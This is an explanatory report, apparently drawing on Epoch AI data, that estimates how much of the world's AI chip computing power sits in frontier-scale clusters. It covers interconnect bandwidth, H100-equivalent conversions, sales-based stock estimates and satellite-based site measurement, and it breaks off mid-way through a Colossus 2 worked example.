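# How much of the world's AI chip stock already sits in frontier-scale clusters

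## What is being counted: chips, clusters and the links between them

Companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once. To work on a single model, the chips have to belong to one cluster, a group that shares one fast network. The share of the world's AI chips already in clusters of that size is uncertain. The closest published figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware. It estimates that the sites in its database of AI data centres held 46% of the world's operational AI computing power on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%).

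The 46% figure is the coverage of a database, calculated by dividing the computing power at the listed sites by an estimate of the world's stock. The share in single clusters could differ a good deal. Epoch AI defines a site as one or more nearby buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, with a shared hardware owner or operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", so one site can contain several separate clusters. The 99 sites also range from under 50 megawatts (MW) of power capacity to more than 1,000 MW, so part of the 46% is in places that are small by the standards of frontier training. Any large site that Epoch AI has missed would raise the share.

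### Accelerators and the training job

The chips counted here are accelerators, processors built for AI arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up about half of them. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon's main line is Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025.

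Training runs a model on large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, step by step. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, and the model would not fit in its memory. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), while Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, holds 288 GB, and training needs memory for much besides the parameters. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within each step. They also run many copies of the split model in parallel on different data. The copies usually have to combine their proposed adjustments at the end of each step before any can continue.

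When chips work in step, they all have to wait for the slowest one. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) describe training traffic as bursts that last milliseconds in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, and warn that one slow machine can throttle an entire cluster and one faulty component can disrupt the job. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that, at frontier scale, every percentage point of time lost to failures, network stalls and restarts can mean days of training. Google aims for more than 97% productive time on its newest training system.

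Running a finished model for users requires fewer linked chips than training does, because each request uses only a small group of them. A million chips scattered across separate rooms can therefore serve many users but be of little use for training one very large model.

### From the rack to the distant campus

The fastest links are inside a scale-up domain, a group of accelerators with dedicated chip-to-chip connections. In Nvidia's current systems, the domain is one rack, the NVL72, in which 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth per GPU for the GB300 NVL72, the version with Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

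Nvidia has lowered the bandwidth figure for the rack's 2026 successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72. When it introduced the Rubin platform, it promised 3.6 TB/s per GPU, double the figure for the older rack. In August 2026 a general Nvidia page about NVLink still listed 260 TB/s per rack, but in November the product page listed 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack. The 3 TB/s figure is more recent and safer to use.

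Google builds much larger scale-up domains, which it calls pods. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, contains 9,216 chips, and each chip has 1,200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) of bandwidth to the others, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The eighth generation's training chip, the TPU 8t, has pods of 9,600 chips and twice Ironwood's bandwidth within the pod, according to Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). Customers could not yet rent the 8t in mid-November 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed it as "Coming soon" and Ironwood as generally available.

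A 9,216-chip Ironwood pod has 128 times as many chips as an NVL72 rack and connects them differently. In the NVL72, switches connect the GPUs. Ironwood chips have direct links only to their nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so a message to a distant chip passes through others. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest such path in a grid of 1,024 chips takes 16 hops. They consider this layout highly efficient for dense training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. It is less suited to models that need every chip to exchange data with every other.

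Outside the rack or pod, data crosses the cluster network through network cards and several layers of switches. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia offers both InfiniBand, a standard from supercomputing, and Ethernet, the ordinary standard for local networks. StorageReview lists 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for each GPU's network card in the GB300 rack, and Nvidia announced 1,600 Gb/s for each Rubin GPU. Google gives each Ironwood chip 100 Gb/s on the data centre network, and Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to four times as much for the TPU 8t.

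These numbers are easy to misread because makers state network speeds in bits and chip-to-chip speeds in bytes (eight bits), and because only some figures add both directions of traffic. StorageReview's comparison lists 1.6 terabytes per second for Rubin's network card, which is eight times too high, since Nvidia's figure is 1.6 terabits. The NVLink figure adds both directions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, and so does the 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth per GPU on Nvidia's current product page. The table below gives every speed in gigabytes per second with both directions added, assuming that network speeds stated in bits are for one direction, as is usual.

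| System | Accelerators in one scale-up domain | Bandwidth per accelerator inside the domain (GB/s) | Bandwidth per accelerator on the cluster network (GB/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 3,000 | 450 | 7 |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 1,200 | 25 | 48 |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2,400 | up to 100 | 24 |

An Ironwood chip using all its links could send 100 GB to others in its pod in about a sixth of a second, but sending the same amount outside the pod would take 8 seconds. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest exchanges, those between parts of the same model, within the scale-up domain where possible, and combine adjustments over the slower network. Google can use a cluster network with low bandwidth because so much fits into one pod. Nvidia's domain ends at 72 GPUs, so far more of the traffic has to leave it,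 and its cluster network has more bandwidth per chip to carry that traffic.

The cluster network also sets how many chips one job can use at full speed. Google's TPUs shared the company's general data centre network until the eighth generation, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*. The TPU 8t has a dedicated network, Virgo, which can link 134,000 chips. Nvidia's reference design for a 100 MW installation has 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

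The next links are those between buildings on one campus. Siman-Tov and Singh write that training now needs more power and space than a single data centre offers, and they present Virgo as part of a "campus-as-a-computer" design. They do not give the bandwidth per chip between buildings or the number of buildings one Virgo network spans. Distance adds little delay within a campus. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so 10 km of cable adds a twentieth of a millisecond each way. The bandwidth depends on how much fibre and how many switches the owner has bought, and outsiders can rarely see either.

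Between campuses the delay grows to about 5 milliseconds each way per 1,000 km. That matters greatly for parts of a model that exchange results many times within a step, and much less for an exchange that happens once per step. Siman-Tov and Singh write that Google connects multiple sites for very large training runs through Jupiter, its general network, which also carries storage traffic. Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can now spread one training job over more than a million TPUs, and Vahdat promises "near-linear scaling" up to a million, meaning that doubling the chips would nearly double the speed. Google made both of these claims when announcing a chip that was not yet on general sale, and neither article gives the bandwidth between sites or a measured run of that size.

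### H100-equivalents

Chips of different generations and makers differ so much in speed that a plain count would mean little. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip, one divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100:

H100e per chip = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

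Google gives Ironwood (TPUv7) a peak of 4.614 × 10^15 operations per second, so one chip is about 2.3 H100e. In Epoch AI's example, a million Ironwood chips come to 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia's current figure for a Rubin GPU is 17.5 × 10^15 operations per second, or 8.8 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100e.

Measuring in H100e makes groups of different hardware comparable. A Vera Rubin rack is about 640 H100e and an Ironwood pod about 21,500. Gupta and Mugazambi give the TPU 8t's speed only in 4-bit arithmetic, at 12.6 × 10^15 operations per second. If its 8-bit speed is half of that, a full Virgo network of 134,000 chips, the largest single network Google has described for its newest chip, comes to roughly 430,000 H100e. That would be less than a third of the estimated 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2 in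 Memphis, the largest site in Epoch AI's database.

The conversion involves some judgement. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives twice the speed used here, because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves the number, since to its knowledge most frontier training does not skip them. The choice of 8-bit arithmetic also affects some chips more than others. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Google lists the same peak for its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Trillium therefore counts as 0.46 H100e by the 8-bit measure and would count as about 0.93 by a 16-bit one. The speeds of Huawei's Ascend chips are uncertain. You et al. found several published speeds for the 910B, from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They found no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so they assumed that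 it was double the 16-bit one.

Peak speed also doesn't measure a chip's memory or links. Even Nvidia, which benefits from advertising peak speeds, writes that peak operations are not the only limit on modern AI workloads. Rubin's peak training speed per GPU is 3.5 times Blackwell Ultra's in Nvidia's 4-bit format, according to StorageReview's launch figures. Its memory bandwidth is only about 2.4 times as high and its NVLink bandwidth about 1.7 times, according to the current product page. Each H100e of Rubin therefore has around half the NVLink bandwidth of an H100e of Blackwell Ultra.

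The error can also go the other way. A November 2026 summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running finished models on long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The higher figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it lists draw, on average, 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Power is only a loose guide to useful work, because a chip waiting for data still draws some. A total in H100e is therefore best read as an upper limit on the computing actually done.

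Some of the error in H100e cancels out in a share. If every chip in the world ran at half its peak, the fraction in large clusters would not change. H100e distorts the share only where the hardware at large sites differs from the hardware elsewhere. It probably does differ, because large sites are mostly new and new Nvidia systems come as NVL72 racks with fast networks, whereas the older stock includes many eight-GPU servers. A measure that gave weight to the links between chips would probably put a larger share in the large sites than H100e does.

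### The share as a fraction

With these units the quantity to estimate is

F(T) = C(T) ÷ S

where S is the operational stock, meaning the computing power of all accelerators in the world that are installed and running, in H100e. C(T) is the part of it in clusters of at least T H100e, and T is the threshold for calling a cluster frontier-scale. All three have to refer to the same date, because the stock grows so quickly. A higher T can only lower the share, so a percentage without its threshold has little meaning.

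Epoch AI's 46% is the same kind of fraction, but its numerator is the computing power of every site in its database. That numerator is too large to the extent that it includes small sites and treats separate clusters on one site as one, and too small to the extent that the database is missing large sites.

Epoch AI's data on chip sales cover accelerators that have been delivered and are ready for installation, including some that are not yet operating. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the whole stock grows at that rate and chips start operating one quarter after delivery, the delivered stock is about 26% larger than the operational stock. Using the delivered stock as the denominator would then turn a true share of 46% into 37%.

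The share, F, matters most if new chips stop arriving. That could happen abruptly because one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and depends on three main memory suppliers and on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A developer who wants a larger cluster can currently buy new accelerators. Without new ones, it would have to bring existing ones together, and the potential gain would depend on how many are still outside the large clusters. Moving every operational chip in the world into frontier-scale clusters would multiply those clusters' combined computing power by at most 1/F, which is 2.2 if F is 46%, 3.3 if it is 30%, and 1.3 if it is 79%, before any losses from moving and connecting the chips.

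## Estimating the world's installed stock

No public register lists the world's accelerators, and most chip makers do not publish how many they sell, so the stock, S, has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Epoch AI relies mainly on company accounts. It estimates how much of a maker's AI chip revenue came from each model, then divides that amount by the model's price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes variants of this approach for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. The result is the delivered stock, which includes chips that are not yet running.

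### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports its data centre revenue and splits it into compute, which is mostly GPUs and the servers around them, and networking. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. A little compute revenue comes from software and rented cloud capacity (about $2 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI counts 95% to 99% of it as hardware.

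Nvidia does not consistently break this revenue down by chip model, so Epoch AI pieces together a timeline of the mix from executives' comments on quarterly results. The Blackwell generation (the B200 and the later B300) brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and, according to Nvidia, nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. The H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, accounted for about 13% from February 2024 until the US government blocked its export in April 2025. Epoch AI groups similar models, such as the H100 and H200 of the older Hopper generation, and sets a few minor ones to zero.

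Prices are harder to establish, because they vary by buyer and Nvidia seldom publishes them. Most Blackwell GPUs ship inside NVL72 racks, which also contain ordinary processors and networking equipment. Estimates for a rack of B200s range from $2.6 million (HSBC, a bank) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm), or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Nvidia records part of that money as networking revenue, and part goes to other companies that assemble the racks. Epoch AI therefore uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, which has more memory, it uses $38,000 to $49,000.

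The calculation for each model is then:

Chips = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

H100e = chips × H100e per chip

B200 sales in the quarter to 26 January 2025 are a simple example, because the B300 had not yet shipped and almost all of the $11 billion in Blackwell revenue came from the B200. Dividing that revenue by about $37,200, the geometric mean of the price range, gives about 296,000 GPUs. The two ends of the range give 262,000 and 333,000. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so the quarter's sales come to roughly 750,000 H100e.

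Epoch AI publishes its figures by calendar quarter, converting from fiscal quarters by assuming a constant sales rate. Of the 91 days in Nvidia's quarter, 65 fell in 2024, which puts about 211,000 of the GPUs in the last quarter of that year. Epoch AI's estimate is 201,198 GPUs (90% interval 171,886 to 234,850), or 508,333 H100e. Excluding the software share closes about half of the gap between the two estimates. The constant rate is a simplification, since Blackwell sales were climbing steeply and January probably had more of them than it implies. Such errors move chips from one quarter to the next but have little effect on a total over several years.

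The intervals for other chips are mostly wider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a typical range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate, and it reports unrounded unit counts only because they make the totals slightly more accurate.

### Checking the count against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.) Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell has about two and a half times the computing power of a Hopper, so the shortfall in Blackwells matters more than the surplus in Hoppers. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, 7% below the roughly 11.6 million implied by Huang's numbers.

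The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per GPU, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, which would imply 5 million GPUs at that price. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026, after a bug fix left the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly. The Hopper estimate has therefore been partly fitted to Huang's figure.

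The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or missed sales of cheaper Blackwell variants. Replacing the model's Nvidia counts with Huang's would add about 0.9 million H100e to a world total of roughly 17 million at that date, which would lower the share of computing power in large clusters by about a twentieth, for example from 46% to 44%.

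### The other makers

The table below adds up the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026, with the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 lowered to the figure it adopted in March. The dates differ because the companies use different accounting periods.

| Maker | Main evidence | Delivered by | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its own compute revenue | 26 October 2025 | 11.4 |
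| Google | Broadcom's AI chip revenue | 2 November 2025 | 3.1 |
| Amazon | Its statement on Trainium2 numbers | End of 2025 | 1.1 |
| AMD | Its data centre revenue | End of September 2025 | 1.0 |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates | End of 2025 | 0.7 |

Google does not disclose how many TPUs it makes, but Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, reports its AI revenue. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of that revenue, with networking products accounting for the rest. Broadcom's AI revenue was $20 billion in its fiscal year 2025, which implies about $13 billion from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of that to Google.

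Epoch AI estimates the price Google pays for a TPU by adding up the manufacturing costs and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50% to 65% of the selling price in recent years. If an Ironwood chip costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom's margin is 60%, Google pays $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $12,500. Epoch AI's middle estimate is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

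The mix of TPU generations makes an even larger difference. In Epoch AI's figures, the sixth-generation Trillium has 0.93 H100e and costs Google about $4,100, while the fifth-generation v5e has 0.2 H100e and costs about $2,700. A dollar spent on Trillium buys about three times as much computing power. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU model, mainly by assuming that Google switched to newer generations sooner. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. The assumed mix depends heavily on conversations with industry experts, because Google and the press have published little about it.

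Separating Google's spending from that of Broadcom's other customers is also getting harder. Broadcom's AI revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip that quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e, twice the computing power of the previous quarter. An error in Google's share of the revenue now matters much more than in 2024.

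AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data centre business, which includes ordinary processors as well as GPUs. It has said that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI has to estimate their share of data centre revenue, using ranges that span 25% to 53% across the quarters. Epoch then draws many random combinations of revenue, price and product mix from ranges like these and reports the median with an interval, as it does for TPUs.

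Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines analysts' counts of Ascend chips, which disagree widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, the research firm Bernstein projected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 chips in total. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers convert to about 390,000 H100e, well below that interval, so the interval understates how much the analysts disagree. The difference between the two estimates is less than 1% of the world stock. Cambricon matters even less, since its published unit sales work out at about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, or some 29,000 H100e.

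Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon. Amazon designs Trainium in-house and rents out access to the chips, so there is no chip revenue to divide by a price. Its outside design partners earn far less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs, and their accounts are of little use for estimating volumes. In January 2026 Epoch AI instead counted about 1 million Trainium2 chips, partly from satellite images, at two large campuses that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. It scaled this up to a total of 2.5 million using rough guesses of how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere.

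Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its Trainium estimate to match. This lowered the world total by about 0.7 million H100e and removed a circular step from the calculation. The earlier Trainium total was extrapolated from two very large sites, so the fraction of Trainium chips at large sites reflected the guesses behind the extrapolation. An early Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 supports the lower number.

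The Amazon estimate has other gaps. "Landed" may mean either delivered or already running. Estimates of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips range from 200,000 to 1 million, though each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. When Epoch AI described its method in February 2026, it also left out Trainium3, which had become generally available in December 2025.

### The total over time

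Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total, more than 15 million H100e. It was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and its Nvidia and Google data ended around the start of November 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026, put the delivered stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operational, assuming chips start work one quarter after delivery.

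Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, again with the lower Trainium2 count, gives the stock at earlier dates. The last column shows the operational stock at each date, which is taken to be the delivered stock one quarter earlier.

| Date | Delivered stock (million H100e) | Operational stock with a one-quarter lag (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| June 2025 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
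| September 2025 | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| December 2025 | about 20 | 16.0 |

The delivered stock was about 0.3 million H100e at the end of 2022 and 1.6 million at the end of 2023, so makers delivered more than 90% of the 2025 stock after 2023.

The computing power added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2023. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every 7 months. That period included 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia ramped up the H100. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate, covering only the period since 2024, of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every 9 months. There are signs of a further slowdown within this newer period, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, as Nvidia had not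 yet booked any sales of its new Rubin GPUs in the quarter to July 2026.

These rates describe new additions, and the total stock can grow at a different pace. It tripled in 2025 because the stock at the start of the year was small compared with the year's deliveries. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at about the same rate, and at any time half of all computing power ever delivered will be less than nine months old.

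Epoch AI last updated its sales database on 24 November 2026. Makers delivered about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If deliveries then grew 2.5-fold a year, the delivered stock was roughly 39 million H100e at the end of September 2026, based on the figures above. Epoch AI separately found that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would give 42 million if that finding covers the same twelve months.

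On the same assumptions, about 46 million H100e had been delivered by 3 December 2026, the date of Epoch AI's 46% estimate. About 37 million of them would have been operational, assuming a one-quarter lag between delivery and operation. Both figures are extrapolations from 2025, and a slowdown during 2026 would make them too high.

### Deployment lag

The correction for deployment lag is by far the largest. Assuming a two-quarter lag instead of a one-quarter lag would reduce the operational stock at the end of 2025 from 16 million H100e to 12 million, according to Epoch AI. If large clusters held 5 million H100e at that date, their share would be 25% of the delivered stock, 31% of the operational stock with a one-quarter lag, and 42% with a two-quarter lag. A longer lag raises the share because it reduces the estimated operational stock but not the count of chips running at large sites.

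There is little evidence on the true lag between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips running in a cluster. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. But the lag can be much longer than installation, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has the chips, for example when it sells to a server manufacturer that still has to build the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months when estimating OpenAI's hardware.

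The lag probably also differs between makers. Epoch AI's TPU figures count chips as Broadcom produces them, before Google installs them. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips may all have been running already, and if so, subtracting a quarter's deliveries would wrongly remove about 0.2 million H100e. Using one lag for the whole world is an approximation, and varying it within the plausible range of one to two quarters changes the share more than most errors in the chip counts do. If the 46% estimate assumes a one-quarter lag, a two-quarter lag would raise it to 58%.

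### Retired, missing and smuggled chips

Epoch AI does not subtract retired or failed chips. It thinks chips probably last three to six years, and few are that old, so the effect is small. Even if owners had scrapped every accelerator delivered before 2024, the operational stock in December 2026 would be only about 1.6 million H100e smaller, which would raise a 46% share to 48%. Failures among newer chips largely cancel out of the share, as long as the counts at large sites also include failed chips.

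Leaving out older chips makes the share slightly too high. Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other makers. Adding 500,000 H100e for the missing chips, more than Epoch AI counts for all of 2022, would lower a 46% share by less than one percentage point.

Chipmakers outside the database could matter more. Epoch AI judges that they probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, based on fairly limited research into each company. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq are also missing. If all the missing chips together made up the full 10% and none were at the sites in Epoch AI's database, the 46% share would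 fall to about 41%.

The missing portion may also be growing. Custom chips for OpenAI and Meta were ramping up in 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Gaming GPUs and other consumer chips matter less here because they are far less suited to large AI workloads.

Smuggling leaves the estimated world total almost unchanged because the count starts from the maker's revenue. A GPU that Nvidia sold to a buyer in Malaysia is included wherever it ends up. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. At about $45,000 per Blackwell GPU, the $3 billion difference would pay for about 67,000 GPUs, or 0.17 million H100e, which is less than 1% of the stock at the end of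 2025. Smuggling affects the frontier-scale share only if the chips sit in a large cluster that outsiders have not identified, which would make the numerator too low.

### Outside evidence for the total

Epoch AI builds on market analysts' published estimates, so agreement between the two is not an independent check. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says its figures are no substitute for the proprietary research that analyst firms sell. The best outside evidence is the makers' own chip counts. Huang's figures for Nvidia convert to 11.6 million H100e and Amazon's for Trainium2 to about 0.9 million, which together make up nearly three-quarters of the roughly 17 million H100e in the table of makers.

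Google's TPUs are the largest part of the remainder. If the TPU estimate were off by a factor of 1.5, the world total would be at most 6% lower or 9% higher. The stock delivered by the end of 2025 is therefore much more certain than the portion of it that was running. But the makers' counts date from October 2025 and early 2026, and the stock has probably more than doubled since, so the totals for late 2026 depend more on assumed prices and growth rates.

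## Estimating the computing power at large sites

Calculating C(T), the numerator of the share, requires a list of large clusters and an estimate of the computing power in each. Researchers first compiled such lists from owners' announcements. They now use satellite images and permits to measure whole sites rather than single clusters.

### Collecting announcements

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 501 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. To find systems, they searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract the systems named in the resulting articles, and added entries from existing lists such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. They looked up each system's chips, owner, location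 and start date by hand.

The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and did so unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), it included 20% to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Coverage by company ranged from none of Apple's computing power to 10% of Amazon's and 43% of Meta's.

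Scaling such a list up to the whole world doesn't work for estimating the share of chips in large clusters. Google rarely publicises its TPU installations, so almost none of its chips would be counted as being in large clusters, however many were. Pilz and colleagues' list also contained only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database of models, though they thought it was broadly representative of how computing power is distributed between countries and sectors.

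Epoch AI last updated this dataset on 13 March 2026, according to its *AI data centers* overview, and a database of sites has effectively replaced it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the database, which then covered 13 large sites in the United States. By the end of November 2026 it covered 99 sites.

### Finding and dating a site

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other organisations' databases. For example, a New York Times report led it to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. While looking for Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for buildings that resemble a company's known data centres. In Madison County, Mississippi, they found buildings on a large area of newly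 cleared land and identified them as Amazon's by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse. The cooling units are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. The diesel generators stand in rows, and the substation connects the site to the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

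Permits provide much of the information missing from the images. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre in the US normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators. Owners used to match backup capacity to the site's peak demand, which made it a good guide to total power. It is a less reliable guide at the largest new sites, where it is sometimes much lower than peak demand.

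The date a building starts operating is harder to establish than its size. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when an owner clears the land and puts on the roof, but not when the chips start running. At Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, Epoch AI took vapour above the cooling towers as a sign that the first building was in use. At Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs a large site for OpenAI, Epoch AI looked at whether construction vehicles had left and how many cars were parked outside. It also uses drones, some with thermal cameras. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* warns that a data centre can be ready for some time before its GPUs are working, so a date based on the building alone tends to be too early.

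Companies can also announce progress too early. In April 2025 Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had finished the steel structures of its site in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed incomplete foundations, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

### From cooling units to H100e

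Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment the site can run. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units, and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It estimates the capacity of each unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates:

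IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment outside the computers. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a second ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other owners unless it has better evidence.

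The next step is to convert IT power into a number of chips. A server contains ordinary processors, memory and networking besides its accelerators, and the data centre also has switches and management machines outside the servers. The formula therefore has two overheads:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is the power of a whole server divided by the power of its accelerators. The IT overhead is the power of all computing equipment divided by the power of the AI servers. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip and calculates the server overhead for Nvidia systems from their data sheets. For other makers, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of B200 GPUs. The site's computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the H100e per chip.

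If a company has said how many chips it installed, Epoch AI instead starts from that number and calculates the power. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying about a quarter before the building opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. Its purchase estimates for some owners depend partly on its own site estimates, so it infers chip types only from the purchase estimates that don't.

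### Working through Colossus 2

The first part of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test because we have both a count of its cooling equipment and a company disclosure. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns the chips. In an image from 8 September 2025, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counts 121 air-cooled chillers, which cool water and blow the heat into the air. It estimates that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each.

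Treating the 200 MW as IT power, and using Nvidia's rating of up to 1,200 watts for a B200 in this type of rack, the conversion is:

- 1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power per GPU
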